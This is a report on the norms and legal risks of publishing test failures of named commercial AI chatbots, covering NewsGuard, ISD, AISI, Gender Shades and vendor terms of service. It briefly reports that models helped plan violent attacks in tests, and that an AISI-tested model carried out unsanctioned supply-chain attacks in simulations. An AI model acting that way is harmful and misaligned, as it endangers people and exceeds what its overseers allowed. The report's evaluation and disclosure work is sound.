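# Publishing failures of named commercial AI products: norms and legal exposure

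## Who publishes AI failures, and what they risk

Companies that sell chatbots and other artificial intelligence (AI) products test them before release and publish some of the results. Outsiders also test the products, and some publish the failures they find. Their work resembles a consumer magazine's test of washing machines or a newspaper's investigation of a car maker. Much of the legal trouble arises because an AI product, unlike a washing machine or a car, usually runs on the seller's computers, and the tester reaches it through an account that the seller can close.

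The vendor is the company that makes or sells the AI product being tested. An evaluator is any outside person or organization that tests an AI product and may publish the result. A named report is a published finding that identifies the product or the vendor, rather than giving only totals or using code names for the products.

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) is typical of reports that name the products tested. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a non-profit that studies disinformation and extremism, published it in September 2026. The researchers asked six AI models about voting in ten US states, in English and Spanish, and collected 2,400 answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 89 percent of the ordinary voter questions in English accurately and completely. Meta's Muse Spark came last with 61 percent and twice gave the wrong date for Election Day.

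Those figures are useful to voters, but a vendor's lawyer would likely read them closely too. Each English score rests on 150 answers, so the gap between third place (xAI's Grok 4.3, at 66 percent) and last place is about seven answers. ISD also had to collect Meta's answers by hand, because Meta was the only vendor that didn't offer comparable access for developers. ISD discloses this and warns that Meta's results are not directly comparable with the others.

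### The people who publish

Academics often care more about why a product fails than about which product it is. *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, a Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI audit of six commercial chatbots, sorted 1,497 wrong answers by cause. Most occurred because the chatbot failed to find the right source or relied on a related but different one.

Non-profit testers and campaign groups tend to start with a particular harm. In 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, worked with CNN journalists who posed as users planning violence. According to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*, Perplexity assisted in every test and Meta AI in 97 percent of them, while Anthropic's Claude was the only one of ten chatbots that consistently discouraged an attack. Consumer groups rank products for buyers. *Can you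 trust AI?*, from the British consumer association Which?, gave Perplexity the best score and Meta AI the worst. Perplexity's first place in this test and last place in the violence test could both be correct, since Which? tested everyday advice.

Journalists run their own tests and report other people's. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), written for the US broadcaster NPR, combined a non-profit's study of seven chatbots with NPR's own test of five. Security researchers look for ways to make a system break its rules. With AI products, they often do this by jailbreaking, which means writing prompts that get a model past its safety restrictions.

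Government bodies also test AI products, and do not always say which product produced which result. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, covertly tested whether ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok would help plan attacks. It released *Artificial Intelligence* to the public in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), GAO identified the four products but labeled the results Platform A to Platform D. GAO's summary does not match the letters to the names.

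Contracted evaluators work under an agreement with the vendor, often before a product's release. They may see far more than an outsider does, but the agreement can govern what they publish. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists freedom from commercial and contractual ties as a particular strength of third-party evaluation. Contracted evaluators give up some of that freedom in exchange for access.

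### Four exposures

The best-documented reprisal is loss of the account or access that testing needs, which a vendor can impose in minutes without going to court. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws.) In one case, an artist reported that Midjourney's image generator had a plagiarism problem, and the company repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning. Suspensions without refunds soon cost hundreds of dollars, and blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to start again. For a laboratory that runs several studies through one account, losing access may be worse than losing the money. The paper omits most of the other cases to protect the researchers,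 so outsiders cannot judge how many suspensions were mistakes by an automatic filter and how many were responses to criticism.

Evaluators also risk liability for breach of contract. Anyone who opens an account accepts the vendor's terms of service, and Longpre and colleagues found that the leading vendors' terms prohibited much of what safety testers do, including jailbreaking. Some software contracts also contain a no-publication clause, which forbids users to publish benchmarks or performance information about a product. The vendor, as the other party to the contract, can sue over a breach. It would ordinarily have to prove that the breach caused a loss, but the evaluator has to pay for a defense even if the vendor can't prove this. In its 2023 terms, Midjourney warned users who knowingly infringed intellectual property at the company's expense that "we're going to come find You and collect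 that money from You."

Anyone who unlawfully accesses a computer system can face criminal charges as well as a lawsuit from the vendor. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, allows both, and its criminal penalties include fines and prison. Copyright law adds a similar risk for anyone who bypasses a technical lock on a protected work. When The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

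A safe harbor is a vendor's promise, or a rule of law, that good-faith research will go unpunished if it meets stated conditions. The US Justice Department defines good faith as testing solely to find or fix a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to make people safer. In 2022 it announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. Vendors can still sue, and their promises not to do so don't bind prosecutors. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reviewed seven developers' policies and found that none gave outside evaluators comprehensive protection.

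The remaining legal exposure comes from what the report says, not how the evaluator tested. Defamation is a false statement of fact, published to others, that harms a person's or company's reputation. Product disparagement, also called trade libel or malicious falsehood, is a false statement about the quality of goods or services that causes financial loss. The vendor can sue for either, and so can a person the report wrongly accuses. The publisher may owe damages if it loses and may still have a large legal bill if it wins.

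Liability for false statements is the one legal risk that easily reaches people who never used the product. For example, a magazine for security managers and slides on the website of Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European child-safety program, both repeated findings from a Center for Countering Digital Hate report and named the products. A publisher who repeats someone else's false statement can generally be liable for it too.

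Two American protections reduce the risk. Public figures who sue must prove actual malice, which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true; large companies often have to meet the same standard. Many states also have an anti-SLAPP law, which lets a court dismiss early, often with costs, a suit aimed at speech on public matters. (SLAPP stands for "strategic lawsuit against public participation.")

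Vendors are the defendants in lawsuits over false statements their chatbots make, but they are the likely plaintiffs if an evaluator is sued for publishing a product's failures. *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, describes several lawsuits of the first kind. In one, the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT invented an embezzlement accusation against him, and a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. An evaluator who prints a chatbot's invented accusation as an example of failure has republished it, and needs to make clear that it is false.

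### Three older practices

Evaluators have borrowed their habits from consumer testing, security disclosure and journalism, which disagree about how much the vendor should know and when.

Security researchers use coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the vendor about a flaw privately and agree with the vendor on when to make it public. Until then, the researcher withholds the finding under an embargo, which Longpre and colleagues say usually lasts 90 days. Journalists offer a right of reply, which means they let the party they criticize answer specific allegations and report its answer fairly. Consumer testers put more weight on buying the product as any customer would, so that the vendor cannot supply a specially prepared sample. The table shows the usual pattern, though individual organizations depart from it.

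| | Consumer testing | Security disclosure | Journalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does the tester get the product? | Buys it at retail, usually without saying who is buying | Uses an own copy, or a live service within limits the vendor has set | Uses it as an ordinary customer, or relies on documents and sources |
| Does the vendor get a warning? | Sometimes, mostly when the result is bad or shows a danger | Yes, in private and in technical detail | Yes, with the specific allegations |
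| How long does it get? | No common period; a safety hazard may go public at once | Usually 90 days | Hours or days, longer for a complex investigation |
| Does the report name it? | Yes, down to the model; buyers need the name | Yes, once a fix is out or the embargo ends | Yes, as a rule |
| What happens to its answer? | May appear beside the result; a proven testing error can change the score | Its fix and its own notice often appear together with the finding | The story reports it, even if it is a flat denial |
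| How do errors get corrected? | A retest and a revised rating | A revised or withdrawn advisory | A correction printed with the story |

NPR corrected its chatbot story, which had misstated the employer of a man it quoted, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

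AI evaluators have no settled disclosure norms of their own. Researchers who spoke informally with Longpre and colleagues in 2024 differed widely on whether to notify a company before publication and whether to release the prompts that caused a failure. These researchers had chosen to do such work despite the risks.

### Why AI products fit none of them exactly

Consumer testing assumes that a product behaves the same way each time, so a tester who doubts a result can run the washing machine again. A chatbot composes its answers partly by chance, so the same question may get a correct answer now and a wrong one an hour later. ISD asked each question once per model and calls the result a snapshot, not a stable performance gap. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and scored consistency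 along with accuracy. This took more work and meant covering fewer questions, 22 in the first report.

The product can also change during the work. *AI and Elections*, from the US non-profit States United, tested Google's AI answers in autumn 2025 and again in early 2026, and found that the output had changed, more noticeably on elections than on other subjects. A vendor can alter a model, its instructions or its filters on its own servers without telling anyone, and the evaluator has no copy of the old version to retest. ISD collected the answers it studied in June 2026, published in September, and cautioned that the models' behavior might shift as the election approached.

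What counts as "the product" can also be unclear. ISD tested five of its six models through an application programming interface (API), which software developers use and which may lack the consumer app's safeguards. In NPR's story, Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the testing used its developer interface. ISD replied that the web version gave comparable results, McQue reported. Consumer testers avoid this objection because they buy the same product as customers.

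In security disclosure, an embargo gives the vendor time to patch a flaw, on the expectation that publication will do little harm once it is fixed. A false answer from an AI product often has no single faulty line of code behind it, though some AI failures do resemble bugs. When Full Fact went back to chatbots after publishing fact checks, Grok had dropped a false quotation that it had attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but it then stated that Mamdani was not the mayor. One Gemini model now recognized certain AI-made images of Earth as fake, while two others continued to give incorrect information. For failures like these, a 90-day embargo has no obvious end point, because nobody can say with confidence that the vendor has fixed the problem.

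The journalist's right of reply carries over more easily, but a vendor can respond properly only to what it can check. In May 2026 Forum AI, a company whose chief executive once ran news partnerships at Meta, published a test of how chatbots handle news. Anthropic's spokesperson responded that the company would "welcome the opportunity to review the underlying data," as reported in The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). A car maker could repeat the test on one of its own cars, but a chatbot may never repeat the answer it gave one tester. The evaluator's record may be the only evidence of that answer, apart from any logs the vendor keeps.

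## Deciding whether to name the product

An evaluator that has recorded a chatbot's wrong answers must decide whether to name the chatbot. It can publish each product's name with its score, publish one total for all the products tested, or list individual scores under codes instead of names. It can also send named scores privately to vendors or regulators, or warn vendors first and name them publicly some weeks later. These options are easy to combine. NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods and rates the reliability of news sites, has used most of them on much the same set of chatbots.

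### Arguments for and against

Buyers have the most obvious interest in knowing which products failed. When NewsGuard began testing ten chatbots every month in 2024, the chatbots repeated false claims in 30 percent of their answers. The worst did so in 70 percent and the best in 6.67 percent, according to IDM's *NewsGuard Launches AI News Misinformation Monitor*. NewsGuard did not name either chatbot, so readers could not use the results to switch from the worst to the best. Because the 30 percent figure covered all ten chatbots, the best one's vendor also shared the blame for errors its product rarely made.

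Naming also lets the vendor argue back in public. In the test described in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NewsGuard put 30 questions about Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods to six chatbots. NPR collected results from four search engines, judged all the answers and named every product. A Google spokesperson objected that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links, and that people rarely ask such questions. The first objection had some substance, because NPR counted muddled answers as failures as well as completely wrong ones. If NPR had used code names, Google could hardly have raised that objection publicly without revealing which product was its own.

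However, naming the product increases several of the evaluator's risks. A company that readers can't identify will struggle to show that a report damaged its reputation, though it can still close the evaluator's account if it recognizes the test. If the report names the product, the old score may also turn up in searches long after the vendor has changed the product.

If a test measures how readily chatbots give dangerous help, such as help planning an attack, a ranking of named products may be useful to attackers as well as to parents and employers. This is a reasonable case for code names like those GAO used in its covert tests. Naming the products but withholding the prompts would give less protection, since an attacker could try different wordings on the chatbot that did worst.

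Reporting only totals gives products less anonymity than it seems to. NewsGuard listed the products it tested, so anything it said about all of them applied to each. The June 2025 edition of *AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson, 2025) reported that six of 11 chatbots had repeated a false story about a Chinese military cargo plane flying to Iran. It didn't identify the six, but it did name Perplexity and Grok, whose automated accounts on X had publicly endorsed the same story. An evaluator who promises anonymity would need to decide in advance whether the promise covers errors that are already public.

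### NewsGuard's change of policy

NewsGuard withheld names from an early audit in June 2024, which put 57 prompts based on Russian disinformation to each of ten chatbots. About a third of the answers repeated the false claims, some with a disclaimer. NewsGuard said it left out individual scores because the problem was pervasive across the industry. Even so, none of the ten companies responded when the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre invited them to, according to its *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows*.

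The monthly tests followed the same policy. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*, analysts take ten false claims then circulating online and ask each chatbot about every claim in three ways: as a neutral user, as a user who assumes the claim is true, and as someone trying to produce misinformation. NewsGuard published only the totals. IDM reported that NewsGuard shared the named results with the European Commission and the US government's AI Safety Institute.

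NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* gives the fullest defense of anonymity, based on a comparison between chatbots and social media. NewsGuard argued that social networks shared a design that rewards divisive or false posts because they attract clicks, and that "naming and shaming" one company at a time had made this fault look like one company's problem. It said that chatbots also shared weaknesses, such as trouble with breaking news, and that a published ranking would draw attention to whichever product came last. NewsGuard added that it might begin to identify individual scores as chatbots became widely used consumer products.

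The argument works best when the products all perform about equally badly. Here the scores ran from 6.67 to 70 percent, so the differences between vendors were at least as interesting as what they had in common. But some of the difference may have come from caution, since a chatbot that declines to discuss the news will repeat few false claims about it. In that first monthly test, the chatbots gave no real answer 29 percent of the time.

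In June 2025, NewsGuard let anyone download an anonymous version of its May audit and said that people who worked at AI companies could request the version with names (*AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots*, 2025). This compromise meant that vendors could now see how they compared with their competitors without their customers seeing the same comparison.

On 4 September 2025, NewsGuard published the names of the chatbots in its audit. NewsGuard (2025) reported that the ten chatbots had repeated false claims in 35 percent of their answers that August, up from 18 percent a year earlier. Its chief operating officer, Matt Skibinski, said the company had kept the results anonymous to encourage vendors to collaborate, but that "the stakes have grown too high." NewsGuard also said that after a year of audits its data was robust enough to draw conclusions about individual companies.

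Inflection's Pi did worst, with false claims in 57 percent of its answers, followed by Perplexity with 47 percent. ChatGPT and Meta AI each had 40 percent. Google's Gemini had 17 percent and Anthropic's Claude had 10 percent, the lowest of the ten. Euronews (2025) and other outlets repeated each product's score, which they could not have done with any earlier edition.

When NewsGuard named the products, it also released an older result that favored Perplexity. The Decoder reported that Perplexity had refuted every false claim put to it in August 2024. Customers could have used that information at the time, and the company would presumably have wanted to advertise it. By the time NewsGuard released the result, the product was repeating nearly half of the false claims.

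The headline figures in NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) call for some caution because the share of prompts that the chatbots declined to answer fell from 31 percent to zero over the year. If refusals count as failures, as they did in NewsGuard's own monthly fail rate, the chatbots improved, with the fail rate dropping from 49 percent to 35 percent. Whether they got worse depends on whether users are better off with no answer than with one that is wrong a third of the time. For election news, I expect most people would prefer no answer, but NewsGuard's figures can't show whether they would.

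The monthly rate also varied considerably. NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reports 20 percent for July 2025, a month before the 35 percent that made the news. Although NewsGuard cited a year of data, it based the published ranking on August's round alone, with 30 prompts per product. That is enough to distinguish Pi from Claude, but not ChatGPT from the products ranked next to it.

Naming the vendors didn't get them to reply either. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported that NewsGuard emailed all ten companies for comment and none responded.

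NewsGuard had called the September report a special anniversary edition that broke from its standard practice, and its public pages have since returned to withholding individual scores. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) for January lists the 11 chatbots tested and gives one figure for all of them, more than 28 percent. The page for the May 2026 edition lists the products but gives no figure. Readers have to fill out a form with their details to get the full report. NewsGuard's work with NPR that summer did name products, but NPR analyzed the answers and published the story.

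NewsGuard also markets its data to AI companies, which use such data to train models and build safeguards, so the vendors it grades are potential customers. That could make an evaluator reluctant to embarrass them or keen to show them how much help they need. The commercial interest therefore doesn't clearly favor either naming products or withholding their names, but readers should know about it when they weigh NewsGuard's reasons.

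### Code names in government testing

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body then called the AI Safety Institute, at first published test results under code names. AISI (2024) called five models from major labs Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. Several could complete simple cybersecurity challenges meant for high-school students, and all five were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks.

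Color code names, unlike totals, let a reader follow one model from test to test and see whether a model that is good at chemistry is also good at hacking. But outsiders can't repeat the work. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) pointed out that the public didn't know the models' names or whether the institute had been given their latest versions.

Six months later the institute was naming the models it tested. According to its blog, AISI and its American counterpart published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and one of OpenAI's o1 that December. Each evaluation covered a single new model before its release, and a code name would have made the report nearly useless.

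The institute continued to pool results. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, drew on tests of more than 30 systems and aimed to show broad trends, "not benchmark or compare specific models or developers." Its summary reports that, of two models released six months apart, one took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as the other, but it names neither. That is probably enough for a study of trends, though a company choosing between the two models would want to know which was which.

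In 2026 AISI often named the models it tested, including in unfavourable findings. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, covers two models that had broken into Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, and it warned that the results do not reflect how the models perform with the safeguards on, as they are for the public. A headline that named the models but left out that warning would mislead customers about the product they use.

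Governments have not settled on one practice. GAO was still using code letters weeks before AISI's December report. Evaluators under contract with a vendor may not get to choose whether to name the product.

### Whether naming improves the products

The best-known evidence that naming works comes from Gender Shades, a 2018 paper by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru on commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. They tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++) on a set of faces balanced by gender and skin type. The products made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

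Gender Shades also named the three vendors after a delay. The researchers sent them the paper in December 2017 with the company names removed, and told them when it would become public. The names became public about seven weeks later, in February 2018, along with coverage in The New York Times.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not tested or named. In the table, the gap is a product's error rate on the group it handled worst minus its error rate on the group it handled best.

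| Company | Named in 2018? | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |

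All three companies named in Gender Shades released new versions within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. IBM and Microsoft both referred to the study when they announced their updates, which is better evidence of a connection than the timing alone, because facial analysis was improving anyway. Raji and Buolamwini think naming several competitors at once helped, since each would look worse if another fixed its product first.

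The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker than it looks. Nobody had tested their products in 2017, so they may have improved just as fast from a worse start, and Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge that they can't draw conclusions about how fast the two companies improved. The researchers also chose the companies non-randomly, adding Kairos because it had engaged publicly with the first study and Amazon because it was selling facial recognition to police.

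Even for the three named companies, naming came with a private warning, press attention and a detailed account of what was wrong. IBM had updated results ready when the study became public, so it had probably started work while the names were still secret. It may have acted because it expected to be named, or because it had learned of a fault it could fix. Some of the improvement might also be specific to the test, since the published paper gave companies enough information to build a similar set of faces and tune their software to it.

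Later tests of chatbots don't distinguish between these explanations. NewsGuard's total was lower in January 2026 than in August 2025, when NewsGuard named the vendors, but the total was even lower in July 2025, before NewsGuard had named any. NewsGuard also uses different false claims in each round.

Vendors reacted more quickly to NPR's findings in 2026, but their reaction is harder to interpret. NPR shared with Microsoft the searches for which Bing's AI summaries had failed, and those searches no longer produce a summary. Google said it had already updated some of its responses. Users who type those exact questions are less likely to get a false answer, but Bing may do no better on the next false story. To find out, an evaluator would have to test the products again with new questions. To learn whether naming the products made the difference, the evaluator would also have to tell every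 vendor about its failures and then publish the names of only some of them, chosen at random.

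## What terms of service forbid, and whether the bans hold

Before deciding whether to name a product, an evaluator needs to know whether it has already agreed not to publish anything about the product. Luma AI's *Terms of Service* (2026) forbid users of the company's video generator to "publish benchmarks or performance information about the Services." Someone who tried 50 prompts and blogged about the results would probably be in breach, whether ten had produced garbled videos or all 50 had worked.

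A vendor can easily enforce a rule like this by closing the evaluator's account. Winning damages from the evaluator or a court order against publication is much harder, and US law voids some of these bans.

### Finding the terms that apply

A vendor may have several sets of terms, and which ones apply depends on how the tester accesses the product. Luma has separate terms for its API and for enterprise customers. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cover people who use its API keys, while people who chat with Claude on the website accept consumer terms. The commercial terms also incorporate a Usage Policy and several other documents, so a tester who reads only the main page will miss many of the rules.

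Google's rules are harder to find. Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, found one set of terms for the Gemini API, another for Google's APIs in general and a separate policy on prohibited uses of generative AI. They thought users would struggle to tell which applied.

The tester should save a dated copy of the terms it accepts, because vendors can change them during a study. Anthropic's changes usually take effect 30 days after it posts them or gives notice. Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) allow changes to take effect as soon as the company posts them.

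Legal protection also depends on who the customer is. If an employee accepts Luma's terms on behalf of a charity, the charity is the customer and may have less protection than the employee would have had with a personal account.

### Five kinds of ban

The clauses that matter to evaluators fall into five groups. The table compares four vendors' terms, including Cognition AI's *Enterprise Terms of Service* (2026), which cover the coding agent Devin. "Not listed" means the vendor's main list of restrictions has no such ban. Cognition and Anthropic also require customers to follow separate usage policies, which may contain one.

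| Ban on | Luma AI | Cognition AI | Thinking Machines Lab | Anthropic (commercial) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing results | Yes, any "benchmarks or performance information" | Yes, if published publicly | Bans the benchmarking itself | Not listed |
| Security testing | "any security or vulnerability test" | Not listed | Bans attempts to compromise its servers' security | Not listed |
| Bypassing safeguards | Bans getting around access restrictions | Not listed | Bans bypassing limits on access or use | Not listed |
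| Automated querying | Yes, in very broad terms | Not listed | Yes, if faster than a person with a browser; normal API use is exempt | Not listed |
| Building competing products | Yes | Yes, and training any AI model, without written approval | Yes | Yes, including training competing models |

Thinking Machines Lab sells a service for training and running AI models. Its terms forbid using the service "for benchmarking or competitive analysis," so a tester could breach them without publishing anything. Yet they also list evaluating models as one of the service's purposes, and they don't explain how evaluation differs from benchmarking. They also treat the whole service as confidential information, except for anything already public.

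Luma's ban on automated access covers any "engine, software, tool, agent, device, or mechanism." Read literally, the ban would include web browsers. A court would presumably read it more narrowly, but a script that submits hundreds of prompts to the app is the kind of tool it targets. Large tests, such as ISD's election study, usually need scripts.

Bans on automating consumer apps push evaluators toward the API, where automated use is normal. The vendor can then object that the API lacks the consumer app's safeguards, as Anthropic did in NPR's story. An evaluator can avoid both problems by testing the app by hand, but the sample will be much smaller.

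The bans on competing products mainly target rival AI companies, but some apply more broadly. Luma's customers may not use its output to "create, test, train, or otherwise develop" any AI model. A researcher who made fake videos with Luma to test whether a deepfake detector could catch them would break that rule. Luma also forbids making deepfakes, so anyone checking whether its safeguards stop them would have to attempt something the terms prohibit.

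### The largest vendors

Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to build competing products, reverse engineer or duplicate the service, or help anyone else do so. The restrictions do not mention benchmarks or publishing results. The terms also give customers any rights Anthropic has in the model's outputs, which removes one possible objection to printing a bad answer in full.

The comparison by Davidson and colleagues is a useful guide to what OpenAI, Google and xAI allow testers to do, but a poor guide to what they allow testers to publish. It sorts the rules of those three companies, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, as of November 2025, into 15 categories, none of which concerns publishing test results. However, the categories mostly describe harmful uses of the models, and a no-publication clause could easily be in a separate business agreement. An evaluator should look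 for one in each vendor's terms before signing up.

All five vendors' rules on harmful use prohibit some form of platform abuse, which often includes breaching a model's guardrails. Davidson and colleagues conclude that these rules alone would prohibit independent research into how easily guardrails fail, whether or not anyone calls it red teaming.

Ordinary accuracy tests can also look like misuse. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google ban the use of their models to spread misinformation, and in one of its three prompt styles, NewsGuard poses as someone trying to produce it. A human reviewer could tell from NewsGuard's published method that it doesn't spread the false story, but an automatic filter checks only the request.

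Some rules affect researchers the vendors probably didn't have in mind. OpenAI barred national security work without its review and approval, but Davidson and colleagues found no direct link for requesting a review. Anthropic restricted systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical and safety reasons. That restriction could affect a psychologist studying how well a chatbot recognizes distress. Davidson and colleagues propose a standard "Research Use" addendum explicitly permitting good-faith research with ethical oversight. This would help university researchers most because they already have ethics boards, but a newspaper or a small campaign group might not qualify.

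### Who agreed to the terms

A contract binds the people who agreed to it, and online it isn't always obvious who did. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) describes three arrangements that US courts treat differently. Courts enforce "clickwrap" agreements, which users must click to accept. "Browsewrap" terms are posted somewhere on a site and supposedly bind every visitor, but a federal appeals court has treated them as unenforceable. In a "sign-in-wrap," a notice near the button tells users that continuing means accepting the terms, and courts enforce some of these agreements but not others.

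When Henderson and Lemley wrote their paper, ChatGPT used a sign-in-wrap and Claude required people to accept its terms to open an account. They call the legal requirements for a valid online contract "currently minimal." An evaluator with an account should assume that it has a binding contract with the provider, even if nobody on its staff read the terms.

Someone who tests a product without an account may not be bound by its terms. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal court rejected Meta's claim that Bright Data had breached its terms by collecting public posts from Facebook and Instagram, because Bright Data could reach them without logging in. The same reasoning might protect someone who tests a chatbot open to all visitors. It wouldn't help with the many products that require a login, and the law on computer access raises separate questions.

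A newspaper that reports a charity's test results has no contract with the vendor. The charity is still responsible for its own breach, and Luma's terms also make customers responsible for letting anyone else do what the terms forbid. An evaluator that persuades an account holder to break the terms risks being sued by the vendor for interfering with the contract.

Henderson and Lemley doubt AI terms more broadly, arguing that vendors probably own no copyright in their models' outputs and may own none in the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. US federal copyright law can override state contract claims that would recreate copyright's protections where none exist. This is a good argument against bans on copying outputs or using them to train a rival, but a weaker one against a no-publication clause, which restricts what users say about a product rather than what they copy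 from it.

### Laws that void the ban

No-publication clauses are much older than chatbots. Database companies used them widely, and Princeton CITP's *More on Court Tossing No-Reviews EULA Clause* called them a major impediment to database research. Several researchers had considered challenging the clauses, but none had.

The state of New York sued Network Associates, which sold McAfee antivirus software, over one such ban. The company's diskettes and download page carried a notice that the customer "will not publish reviews of this product without prior consent." The notice also barred customers from disclosing benchmark results without written approval. According to Dyck's *State Standing Up for Users* (2002), the state alleged that Network Associates had used the notice in 1999 to demand a correction or retraction of a firewall review in the magazine *Network World*.

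New York won in January 2003. CRN's *Judge Orders Network Associates To Drop Speech Ban* reported that the judge permanently barred the company from using either rule and ordered it to provide sales evidence so the court could set penalties. Princeton CITP noted that the company also had to tell the state's attorney general before using any new language that banned reviews.

This ruling is of limited use to evaluators. The attorney general had raised free speech, but the court found the notice deceptive under New York consumer law. According to the legal news service Out-Law, the notice gave customers the impression that reviewing the product without consent was illegal. Law Journal Newsletters' *e-Commerce Docket Sheet* (2003) adds that the notice was unenforceable because it was separate from the software's license agreement. That reason doesn't apply to Luma and Cognition, which put their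 bans in the agreement itself.

Congress later went further with the *Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016*, which made certain bans on reviews void from the moment the customer accepts the contract. The Act protects reviews as well as a "performance assessment of, or other similar analysis of" a company's goods or services, a description that fits an AI test rather well.

But the Act applies only if the contract is a standard form that the customer had no meaningful chance to negotiate, and only if the person it restricts is an individual who is party to it. A researcher who pays for a personal Luma subscription probably meets both conditions, so Luma's ban on publishing her results is probably void. A charity with an organizational account may well fall outside the Act. The US law firm ZwillGen, in *The Consumer Review Fairness Act May Require Changes to Your Online Terms*, says the Act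 likely doesn't cover contracts between businesses. Cognition's enterprise terms would usually be contracts of that kind.

This gives staff at a non-profit a reason to test with personal accounts, but the vendor can then sue whoever opened the account for breaking its other rules.

The Act protects reviews but barely addresses how reviewers gather their evidence, so it doesn't clearly void a ban on jailbreaking or automated queries. Thinking Machines Lab's ban on benchmarking is a borderline case because reviewers must test performance before they can publish a performance assessment. A court could treat the ban as a restriction on reviews or as an ordinary rule about using the service.

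A form contract may still forbid people to disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial information, or to publish content that is clearly false or misleading. A chatbot's wrong answer to an ordinary question is hard to call a trade secret, but its hidden instructions, which some jailbreaks reveal, might be one. The Act also does not affect defamation claims, and it may not help people whose contracts fall under another country's law. Anthropic's commercial terms, for example, put customers in Britain and the European Economic Area under Irish law.

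The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state officials enforce the Act. The FTC warns companies that including an illegal clause can break the law even if they never use it against anyone. The Act doesn't expressly let customers sue over such a clause, but a customer whom the vendor sues can argue that the clause is void.

The evaluator can still lose its account. Luma can suspend a user immediately for breaking its main list of restrictions. Thinking Machines Lab can end the agreement "at any time for any reason" with written notice, and Anthropic can do so with 30 days' notice. A vendor with that right doesn't need to rely on a ban that a court might void.

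### What the vendor could recover

In *CrowdStrike, Inc. v. NSS Labs, Inc.*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware listed what a vendor has to prove in a contract claim: an obligation, a breach and resulting damage. Even if the ban is valid and the evaluator has broken it, the vendor still has to prove damage.

Damage is usually the hardest part to prove. A vendor that lost customers after a bad report would have to show that they left because of the report. Some may have left because they noticed the same failures themselves, or because a competitor released something better.

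The contract may also limit the damages a company can recover. Anthropic's commercial terms cap each party's liability to the other. They exclude lost profits and lost goodwill, and limit other damages to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. An evaluator that spent $300 on API calls in that period would owe at most $300 for a simple breach. Thinking Machines Lab caps liability at $100 or a year's fees, whichever is greater, but its cap doesn't cover willful misconduct. It could argue that publishing a benchmark after accepting a ban on benchmarking is willful.

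Indemnity clauses, in which the user promises to cover certain losses the vendor suffers, often from outsiders' lawsuits, can cost much more. For example, if an evaluator gets an image generator to produce a degrading picture of a real person and that person sues the vendor, the vendor could ask the evaluator to cover its losses.

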